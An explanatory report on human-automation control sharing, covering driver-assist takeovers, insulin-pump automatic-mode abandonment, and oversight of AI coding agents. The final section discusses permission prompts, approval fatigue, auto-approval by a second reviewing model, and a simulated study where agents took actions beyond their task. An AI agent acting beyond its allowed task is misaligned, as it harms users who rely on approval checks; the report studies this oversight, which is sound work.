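Some systems also stay on but share little control, resisting the driver so strongly that owners complain of the car "fighting" them. United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries apply but the United States does not, limit this resistance. Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, caps the effort needed to override a lane-keeping system at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Regulation No. 171, adopted in 2024 for driver control assistance systems, also requires that drivers be able to override the system. The force limit protects a driver's ability to correct the car, but makers can meet it with either design.

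### What owners said they would do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has tested whether a driver-assist system's design affects drivers. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars from four makers, all of whom drove at least weekly and used their car's system at least sometimes.

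The owners watched three videos filmed from a car of the make they owned, with its automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car overtook them. After each video, the owners said how they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

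| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Hands-free driving | Owners who would keep both hands off near the swerving trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring switches off until the driver turns it back on | Not allowed | 9% |
| GM Super Cruise | Lane centring switches off, and can resume once the car is back in the centre | Allowed on some roads | 11% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | Allowed on some roads | 7% |
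| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | Not allowed | 3% |

Owners whose systems share the steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, and 48% less likely beside the swerving one. The two groups barely differed on the clear road. Owners with shared steering were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

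Few owners in any group would have kept their hands off, so the hands-off figures sound more dramatic than they are. Beside the swerving trailer, about 10% of owners would have done so with systems that switch off and 5% with systems that stay on. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 22% to 67% for the 48% figure and 9% to 61% for the 40% figure.

In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they then face the "pain" of repeatedly reactivating the system. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the finding that most owners in all four groups, including owners of Teslas and GM cars, thought their system stayed on while they steered. People can hardly be avoiding a nuisance they don't know about, unless they have picked up the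 habit without noticing why, and Mueller does suggest that the influence is implicit.

Different sorts of people may also buy Nissans and Teslas. Mueller and colleagues allowed for how often owners normally drove hands-free when comparing hand positions, and for what owners would do without automation when comparing steering, but they could not allow for every difference between buyers. All the answers are also predictions that people made while watching a screen. On the road, a driver who intends to put both hands on the wheel near a swerving trailer would first have to notice it.

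The owners' mistake about their own cars weakens the argument for switching off. If switching off is meant to make clear who is steering, it has failed with most of the people who use the system every week. Owners were also confused about hands-free driving. Among Tesla owners, 45% thought they could take their hands off the wheel for 30 seconds or longer, which the system doesn't allow. Among GM owners, 59% thought their system wasn't designed for hands-free driving, although GM advertises it as hands-free.

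In each group, between 66% and 76% of owners preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering. Owners who thought they steered better than the system were more eager to take part, much as John Lee's model of trust and self-confidence predicts. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes an earlier survey of more than 1,000 drivers, who were more cautious. More of them preferred hands-on lane centring than hands-free, and they overwhelmingly wanted to trigger lane changes themselves. The owners in the later survey had bought the technology and used it regularly, which may explain most of the difference.

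### Why drivers take over

*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) used cameras and data loggers to examine 739 takeovers on real roads by eight Super Cruise drivers and eight Autopilot drivers, all men. It grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In 63% of them, the driver switched the system off at motorway speed and carried on with little braking or steering. About 40% of these came within a minute of the car reaching an exit or a smaller road.

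A second common group involved firm braking, often shortly before an exit or slower traffic. Only about 14% of cases belonged to the remaining groups, in which the car was crawling behind another vehicle and had often braked or steered too strongly. These cases come closest to a driver taking back control after a failure.

Yang and colleagues had to infer the drivers' reasons from the data, but Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers for their reasons in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*. Seventeen Porsche employees drove to and from work for a week with a system that controls only the car's speed, using maps to slow down for bends and speed limits. They recorded a spoken note after each intervention, which could be a press of a pedal or a change to the set speed.

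Drivers intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or about once every 100 seconds. Some interventions were necessary because the system can't deal with red lights or give way to other traffic, and some corrected bad map or sensor data. But drivers most often intervened because they preferred to drive differently. On one winding road, for example, the car slowed for a bend more than the driver liked, so the driver pressed the accelerator, went round faster and then let the system take over again.

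Yang and colleagues' drivers took over only about once per hour. Much of the difference between their rate and the Porsche commuters' comes from the definitions and the roads. Yang and colleagues counted a takeover only if at least ten seconds of manual driving followed, whereas the Porsche count included even the briefest touch of a pedal. Nearly all the takeovers in Yang and colleagues' study happened on fast main roads, while the Porsche commuters drove mostly on country roads with bends and junctions. A takeover rate is therefore weak evidence about trust without the reasons for the takeovers and their duration.

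Drivers still dislike having to correct the car often. All 17 Porsche drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less, and those who intervened more often were less satisfied. A driver who gets tired of correcting the car might eventually stop using the system. This study couldn't show whether that happens, because it lasted a week and the drivers were told to hand control back after each intervention.

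The design of the controls affects how much automation a driver loses with each correction. In all four systems in the IIHS survey, pressing the accelerator overrides the automation only until the driver releases the pedal, while pressing the brake switches everything off. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), based on 98 trips by two Autopilot drivers, found that even small turns of the wheel switched Autopilot off. A driver who nudged the wheel to avoid a pothole would therefore look the same on an exposure log as one who had stopped trusting the car.

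Drivers also keep particular tasks for themselves. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it, even where they drove with Autopilot more than without it. Similarly, the pasteurisation operators ran one pump by hand and left the rest of the plant on automatic.

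### The seconds around a takeover

The largest recent collection of driver takeovers, in Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds involved the carmaker's own system, and the rest involved openpilot, a driver-assist system that owners can add to their cars. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops at lights, along with unclear cases. This left 6,206, or 38%, in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car.

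In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how each system detects the driver's input. Still, the order suggests that in many cases the driver's action switched the system off, and that the driver was not responding to a sudden loss of help.

Taking control didn't make the car safer straight away. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

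Physics explains most of this. If *s* is the gap and *c* is the closing speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the car is decelerating, relative to the one ahead, by more than *c*²/*s*. In the example that is 3.3 metres per second squared, which is fairly hard braking and takes a moment to build up. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A car that cut all assistance at the first touch of the brake would withdraw help when the danger was greatest, so Wang and Zhou recommend that collision-avoidance systems keep checking during this period.

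Drivers also seem to time their takeovers fairly sensibly. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake and compared the model with the automation's behaviour. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the one ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. This measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, but the result is consistent with drivers reacting to a specific fault, late braking, rather than to a general dislike of automation. Research by Zhao and Gershon, described in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026), similarly found signs of a change of control several seconds in advance in the driver's behaviour, the car's movement and the surroundings.

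The handover is harder when the car starts it. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, recorded 265 occasions on which Super Cruise switched itself off, about once every 21 miles. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to take over if both hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one was on it. Afterwards they looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel, presumably to find out what had happened. They took about six seconds on average to start looking at the road as they had before.

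### Do drivers switch back on?

To find out whether drivers gradually give up on partial automation, researchers have to follow them for longer than a week. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent cars for six to eight weeks to 30 Utah commuters who had never used such a system. The researchers encouraged them to use it on the motorway as often as they felt comfortable, and the commuters had it on more than 70% of the time.

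This share did not change significantly from week to week, and neither did the time drivers took to switch the system back on. Drivers used it less in bad weather, heavy traffic or roadworks and more in easy conditions, which is roughly how designers hope people will use adjustable autonomy.

The researchers told the commuters to drive without automation one day a week, but overall use on the other days held steady. Some people used the automation on the manual days too, apparently by misunderstanding. This was a mild test of whether a return to manual control lasts, because nothing had failed on those days. The commuters were also paid to drive borrowed cars and had been asked to use the system. Owners without that encouragement might give up more easily.

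There is little evidence on how many owners switch lane centring off for good. Most studies recruit people who use it, which leaves out anyone who has already stopped. The IIHS survey offers a rough clue, because Mueller and colleagues turned away 179 people who said they rarely or never drove with their system on. These people make up about 11% of the total when added to those who met all the entry conditions, and about 6% when the total also includes people who later failed a test on recognising the system's dashboard symbols. Some of the 179 may never have tried the system.

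People who avoid these systems give reasons that would apply whether or not the system had ever failed. de Winter and colleagues quote drivers who said they could stay in the lane themselves, the system annoyed them, or it didn't work well. Only the last is clearly a complaint about reliability. To properly test the popular claim that drivers give up on these systems after a failure, a carmaker would have to follow individual owners for years and check whether those who stopped using lane centring did so after a fright, and whether a software update led them to use it again. Carmakers that collect data from their customers' cars could probably do this already.

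### Growing inattention

Drivers can leave partial automation on but stop supervising it. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. After a month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The sample was small, and the 17-fold increase could reflect a very low starting rate.

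A later study of 29 Volvo drivers had more mixed results. The researchers divided them into three groups because the car's software changed twice during the project. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups, this became more frequent in the second half of the month. The third group, which drove after both updates, was about as distracted at the end as at the beginning, more than 30% of the time (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024)).

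The same release describes 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked their attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, and displayed a reminder if it detected none. If the driver ignored the reminder, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over the month, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence a reminder before it escalated. About half the reminders came when a driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough, so the count overstates inattention. But the cameras also showed drivers looking away and taking both hands off more often around the alerts as the weeks passed. The full sequence ended in a lockout 16 times, 12 of them with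 the same driver. In each case, the car forced a driver who trusted it too much to return to manual control.

Cooper and colleagues were less alarmed. Their drivers did not text more with automation on, and the only secondary activity that increased was listening to the radio. The days when drivers were required to drive manually help to explain the disagreement. Drivers looked more tired and fidgeted more with automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but no more than when they were required to. They were choosing automation for dull stretches of road, where people get tired and restless anyway. Comparing automated driving only with manual driving by choice will therefore tend to overstate how much of the boredom is due to automation.

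That can't fully explain why attention fell over time. Cooper and colleagues' drivers also set off more warnings as the weeks passed, and the AAA Foundation (2023), a US road-safety charity that reported on the same project, found that attention to driving under automation fell significantly after six weeks, at least on simpler roads. Some of the change may have come from getting used to the car and its cameras, since fidgeting increased whether or not the automation was on. Even so, the evidence better supports growing inattention, which is a partial drift to full delegation, than a growing preference for manual driving.

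Shared steering may slow this drift by giving drivers a reason to keep their hands on the wheel, but it doesn't stop the drift. In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board met to consider its investigation of two crashes involving BlueCruise, which stays on while the driver steers. According to Wu, one driver had been using the car's touchscreen or other built-in controls, and the other had been using a phone and was impaired by alcohol. BlueCruise also allows hands-free driving on some roads, so drivers can go for long periods without making any of the small corrections that shared steering permits.

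## Insulin pumps whose users left automatic mode

Tesla's Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored all its warnings. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump also switched itself back to manual, but often because it lacked a blood test or a good sensor reading, and many users got tired of having to return it to automatic mode. In four clinics, between 14% and 33% of users stopped using automatic mode. Medtronic then redesigned the software, and users of the next model, the 780G, spend much more of their time in automatic mode. The redesign accounts for some of that improvement, but probably less than the headline figures suggest.

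### A pump that does half the job

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the body over the years. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can make someone pass out. A pump delivers a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses called boluses, mostly at meals.

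A hybrid closed-loop pump automates basal insulin. A sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes, and software increases, reduces or stops the basal supply to bring glucose towards a target. The user still has to enter the grams of carbohydrate in each meal. This is partial delegation by function, as in a car that controls its speed while the driver steers.

In manual mode, the pump follows a programmed schedule, but users can keep some automation. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 summary for the 780G, reproduced in Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*, they can still have the pump suspend basal insulin when it predicts low glucose.

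Users had to do some work to keep Medtronic's 670G pump in its automatic setting, Auto Mode. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* told them to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick blood test at least every 12 hours, and recommended doing so three or four times a day. The pump could also require extra tests to enter or stay in Auto Mode. If it lacked the data it needed, it delivered a cautious fixed dose for up to 90 minutes, then switched to manual mode if the user hadn't resolved the problem.

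### How many people stopped

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed patients at Stanford who started on the 670G in 2017 and 2018. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget and colleagues, 2020) did the same with children and young adults in Colorado. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reported the experience of a clinic at Boston Children's Hospital, and *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* described hybrid closed-loop users at a clinic in Perth.

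| Clinic | Users | Followed for | Gave up automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 79, aged 9–61 | 12 months | 33% |
| Colorado | 92, average age 16 | 6 months | 30% |
| Boston | 83, aged 6–25 | Some months | 19% |
| Perth | 71, average age 12 | More than 6 months | 14% |

The lower rates in Boston and Perth may reflect who was using the pumps. The Boston patients had all asked for the 670G and had used a pump and a sensor before, and nearly all the Perth children had worn a sensor.

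At Stanford, most of the people who stopped using Auto Mode did so early. At least 22 of the 79 had stopped by three months, 27 by six months and 28 by nine. At twelve months the number was 26, so one or two people may have gone back to Auto Mode, but these are net figures, and more people may have stopped or restarted than they show. In Colorado people stopped later, 10 in the first three months and 18 in the next three.

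The difference between stopping and continuing can also be small. The Colorado researchers counted people as having stopped if they used Auto Mode less than 10% of the time, while some of the Boston patients who "continued" used it only about 10% of the time.

### Why they stopped

Lal and colleagues report why 26 people stopped using automatic mode. Sixteen had problems with the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycaemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. In Boston, the main complaints were too many calibrations and the pump forcing people out of Auto Mode. In a questionnaire reported in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (2020), the Colorado patients who stopped rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time the system took up as its worst features. Some were also disappointed with their glucose levels, and parents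 mentioned the expense.

Fear of what the pump might do with the insulin seems to have been a minor reason for leaving automatic mode. In Colorado, average scores for fear of hypoglycaemia and for diabetes-related distress didn't change over the six months. Some users who complained about the sensor may have distrusted its readings, but most of the reasons were about effort. John Lee's model of trust and self-confidence has no separate term for effort. A 670G user could trust the algorithm completely and still decide automatic mode wasn't worth four finger-pricks a day.

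Many of these people would probably have benefited from the automation, so their leaving was disuse. In both Stanford and Colorado, people who spent more time in Auto Mode had lower HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, though part of this may be because people who test their blood conscientiously do better in any mode. The Colorado patients who started with the highest HbA1c improved most but were also more likely to quit. Each extra percentage point of HbA1c at the start multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7 (with a wide confidence interval, 1.1 to 6.3). The Perth clinic found no such pattern, though only ten of its patients stopped.

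### Exits forced by the pump

After a forced exit, the 670G stayed in manual mode until the user acted, unlike a car whose automation resumes when the driver releases the accelerator. The user might have to find a glucose meter, prick a finger and enter the result.

Suppose a teenager sleeps through a request for a blood test, and the pump switches to manual during the night. The teenager wakes up late for school and leaves it in manual until the evening. The log shows most of a day in manual, although the teenager never decided against automation. If this happens several times a week, the teenager gets less benefit from Auto Mode and has less reason to do the next finger-prick. This is a version of Lee and See's feedback loop, started by the pump rather than the user.

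The pump could also make it needlessly hard to return to automatic mode. Medtronic's *Repeated Blood Glucose (BG) Requests with MiniMed 670G System* acknowledged complaints about repeated requests within 45 minutes, which made it "challenging to enter or stay in" automatic mode. The company changed the software in the sensor's transmitter and offered replacements. Some of the clinics' patients may have quit before they could benefit from the change.

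### Time in automatic mode

The Colorado patients used Auto Mode 65.5% of the time in the first month, 56.2% at three months and 51.2% at six, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019). Their sensor use fell from 80.2% of the time before they started Auto Mode to 72.4% at three months and 68.1% at six. Of the 28 who gave up Auto Mode, 21 also stopped wearing the sensor. If all these percentages are shares of total time, Auto Mode was on for about three-quarters of the time people wore the sensor at both three and six months. Much of the decline in Auto Mode use between those months would then come from people wearing the sensor less, and wearing a sensor is a nuisance in manual mode too.

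Lower sensor use doesn't explain the Perth figures. Children there wore the sensor roughly 80% of the time at six months, about as much as before they started, but their time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. This is closer to a real return to manual control.

Older users stayed in automatic mode more of the time. The medical news site the limbic reports on an American study of 276 people using the 670G. Those under 26 used automatic mode 71% of the time, and their use fell over the year. Use did not fall among people aged 26 to 49, who used it 79% of the time, or among those over 60, who used it 85% of the time.

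Training may also matter. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* reported that no children dropped out in the first three months after a clinic in Qatar started them on the 670G with a structured ten-day course. They wore the sensor a median of 92% of the time. The children had never used a pump before (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020, *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*), so they had no easier pump to compare the 670G with. About a fifth of the eligible candidates had declined to take part, probably including the most reluctant families.

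### What Medtronic changed

The 780G went on sale in Europe in 2020, and the American regulator approved it in April 2023. The main differences from the 670G are:

| | 670G | 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A blood test at least every 12 hours | The same with the older Guardian 3 sensor; none required with the newer Guardian 4 |
| High glucose | The pump may suggest a correction bolus after the user enters a blood test | The pump can give correction boluses by itself, as often as every five minutes |
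| Glucose target | 120 mg/dL | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL |
| Leaving automatic mode | Frequent forced exits | Adjusted safeguards, to reduce exits |
| Alerts and screens | Many alarms | Fewer alerts and clearer messages |

The safeguards were there to stop the pump from dosing on bad data, but a randomised trial, FLAIR, suggests that changing them wasn't dangerous. In *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults*, people spent 0.46% of the time with very low glucose on the new algorithm and 0.50% on the old one. A trial with 113 people can't rule out a rare accident, but the 670G seems to have been sending people back to manual more often than their safety required.

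### How much the redesign explains

Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, analysed data that 4,120 users in nine countries had uploaded to Medtronic. The users were in automatic mode 94.1% of the time, over an average of 54 days. They left it 0.9 times a week, 0.5 times by choice and 0.4 times because the pump forced them out. Compared with Colorado's 51%, this seems to show that the problem was solved.

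The two figures are not really comparable. Da Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for Medtronic, acknowledge that they don't know how many users gave up. Anyone who stops wearing the sensor or uploading data drops out of the average. Leaving out the 28 people who quit in Colorado would raise that clinic's six-month figure from 51% to between 69% and 74%, depending on how much they still used Auto Mode. The 780G data also cover less than two months per person on average, and use of the 670G was higher in its early months too.

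The 670G also looked good in uploaded data. Da Silva and colleagues cite an analysis of 14,899 670G users, whose glucose was in the recommended range (70 to 180 mg/dL) 72% of the time, compared with 57% in Colorado. The figure for 780G users was 76%, so the gain is about four percentage points when both pumps are judged on uploads.

FLAIR gives the cleanest estimate of the new algorithm's effect on time in automatic mode. Its participants, aged 14 to 29, used each algorithm for 12 weeks in random order. Cai explains in *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms* that they had the same pump and sensor throughout. Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas ‘user-friendly’ option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that they spent 75% of the time in automatic mode with the old algorithm and 86% with the new one. Their glucose was in range 63% of the time with the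 old algorithm and 67% with the new one, again a gain of four points.

The new algorithm raised time in automatic mode by about 11 percentage points. That accounts for a bit under a third of the 38-point gap between Colorado at three months (56%) and Medtronic's uploads (94%). With the same old algorithm, users spent 19 points more of their time in automatic mode in FLAIR than in Colorado, likely because of differences in the people, the training and the attention that comes with a trial.

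Eleven points may underestimate the effect of the whole redesign. FLAIR didn't test the sensor that needs no calibration, and trial staff may have helped people put up with a 670G they would have abandoned at home. On the other hand, the participants knew which algorithm they were using, and some may have been more patient with the new one. The users whose uploads Da Silva and colleagues analysed stayed in automatic mode even though they still tested their blood 3.4 times a day on average. This is only a small clue, but automatic corrections and fewer forced exits probably did more than the new sensor to keep them there.

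Clinics report different amounts of time in automatic mode with the 780G. The 28 children and adolescents in *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life* were in automatic mode 99.8% of the time at a 48-hour check, which is too early to show whether they kept using it. In *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients*, 107 users spent 85% of the time in automatic mode, almost the same as in FLAIR. *Six-Month Effectiveness of Advanced vs. Standard Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Tornese, Buzzurro and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 users of the 670G with 24 users of the 780G at one Italian clinic. After six months, average HbA1c was 7.7% with the 670G and 7.1% with the 780G, but the study was not randomized.

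Users of the 780G may well stay in automatic mode. *Long-term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, published in 2025, found that improvements in glucose lasted for two years. They probably would not have lasted if many of the subjects had gone back to manual mode, though glucose is only indirect evidence of which mode people use.

Some barriers have little to do with the pump's design. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* mentions a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31% of users never turned on automatic mode. Common reasons for stopping include problems with reimbursement and supplies. In an English pilot with 251 children, described in *Long-term assessment of the NHS hybrid closed-loop real-world study*, the health service paid for everything, so families would not have faced the expense that some Colorado parents complained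 about.

### Leaving more to the pump

Automatic corrections also make it easier for users to skip announcing meals to the pump, which is still their job. In FLAIR, 36% of the bolus insulin under the new algorithm came from automatic corrections. Richard Bergenstal, who presented the trial, saw this as a valuable backstop for teenagers who don't take their insulin before eating. Da Silva and colleagues could compare 812 users before and after they turned on automatic mode, and the boluses these users started themselves fell from 6.0 to 4.8 a day. Some of the missing boluses were presumably corrections that people no longer needed to make, but others may have been for meals they no longer bothered to announce, which would be a small drift towards full delegation.

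### People who quit the 670G

Clinics haven't yet shown what happens when someone who gave up on the 670G gets a 780G, which would be the most direct test of whether people stay in manual mode after the problem that drove them there is fixed. The closest evidence comes from the 780G's main American trial, which had 157 participants. MDedge's *Automated insulin delivery system ‘getting better and better’* (2020) reports that they were in automatic mode 95% of the time, "compared with 33%" for people who had previously used the 670G. The article doesn't make clear whether the 33% describes some of the same people before they changed pumps. If it does, they had largely abandoned automatic mode and took it up again once it was less trouble. However, people who volunteer to test a new pump are more willing than most to give automation a second chance.

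## Permission settings in AI coding agents

Users of Medtronic's 670G pump could avoid its constant requests by leaving automatic mode. AI coding agents also make constant requests, but their users can avoid the requests by giving the agent more freedom, and many do. In data from 2026, developers handed over more of the work and approved most requests with little scrutiny. They also took work back, though usually for one task or one kind of action.

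### Five settings

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a login error. The agent might search the code for the login page, edit two files, run the tests, and edit a file again after one fails. Everything the agent does from the developer's request until it stops is one turn. The developer can review the new code before accepting it, but some actions, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a website, do damage immediately.

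Much of the published data concerns Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Its main settings are:

| Setting | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Plan first | The agent writes a plan and waits for the user to accept it |
| Approve each action | The agent reads files freely but asks before it edits a file or runs a command |
| Allow listed commands | The same, except that commands on the user's list run without a prompt |
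| Automated check ("auto mode") | A second model allows or blocks risky actions |
| Bypass all prompts | Nothing; the agent acts |

The user can interrupt at any time in every setting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code across a range of autonomy levels, from behaving much like a simple chatbot when it plans first to taking many steps alone when approval is automatic. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, approving each action is level 5, and bypassing all prompts is about level 7. OpenAI's Codex has a setting similar to auto mode, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

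Coding agents are a better test of the popular claim than Patriot was, because they have working settings between manual control and full autonomy, and a user can switch between them with a keystroke. After a bad experience with bypassing permission prompts, a developer can go back to approving commands without giving up the agent.

### How use changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval, so the agent never had to ask permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

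Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so there is little need to interrupt. Once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions would probably rise even if nobody watched more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. The figures show that experienced users still step in, but not whether they notice as many problems as they did when they approved each action.

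The most common reasons for interrupting, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, were:

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

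The user clearly took over the work in only two of these cases, which make up 14% of interruptions, and neither implies that the agent had failed. A user who corrects the agent is more like a driver who presses the accelerator through a bend and then lets the car resume.

The study has several limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers one company's product, and Claude sorted the interruptions by reason because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Software is unusually easy to test, so people in other fields may be slower to stop checking each step. Since new users had to approve every action by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may be people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

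Another problem is that only heavy users reach 750 sessions. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so those who got that far must have averaged about five sessions a day. Anyone who tried the agent and disliked it had dropped out long before. If people who favour auto-approval also use the agent more, the average rate of auto-approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed a setting. Medtronic's uploaded pump data had much the same weakness.

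Independent data also show developers handing more work to agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% eight months later. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 where person and agent shared the writing and 0.12 where the person wrote everything, although the kinds of project may also have differed.

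These developers were still paying attention to the results. They interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4% to 5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and they did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when it wrote only some of it. This suggests that people who let an agent write everything still supervise it. But most of this supervision took place after the agent had acted, too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

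### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts are meant to let users stop dangerous actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts, but Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse.

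A rejected plan may need only one change, but the user has to read the plan to know that. Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts, because a plan usually comes before the work starts and explains what the agent intends to do, while a prompt shows one command from the middle of the work. A busy developer may also see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with all approval prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Between a quarter and a half of these users, depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages, had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. Someone with such a rule still appears to be approving actions one by one, just as a clamped predictive controller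 still appears to be on.

To find out whether people read the prompts that remain, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when the tester had already seen 50 or more prompts.

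The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. The decline from 17% to 5% is more convincing evidence of fatigue, since the stakes were equally low throughout. (Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.)

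Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% of those 107 believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third interviewee described generating code three hours before a deadline and reading none of it.

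Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and a person then explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions. Writing rules in advance therefore didn't spare people the prompts or help them give better answers.

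*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking whether approvals have become a formality by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and by testing them with planted errors that the system blocks before they can do harm. These checks are a better guide than the approval rate, which can also lead software to infer the wrong user preferences. For example, *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that checks in less often with developers who approve nearly everything, though some of them may just be tired.

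### The automated check

Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with those of a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts the agent's actions:

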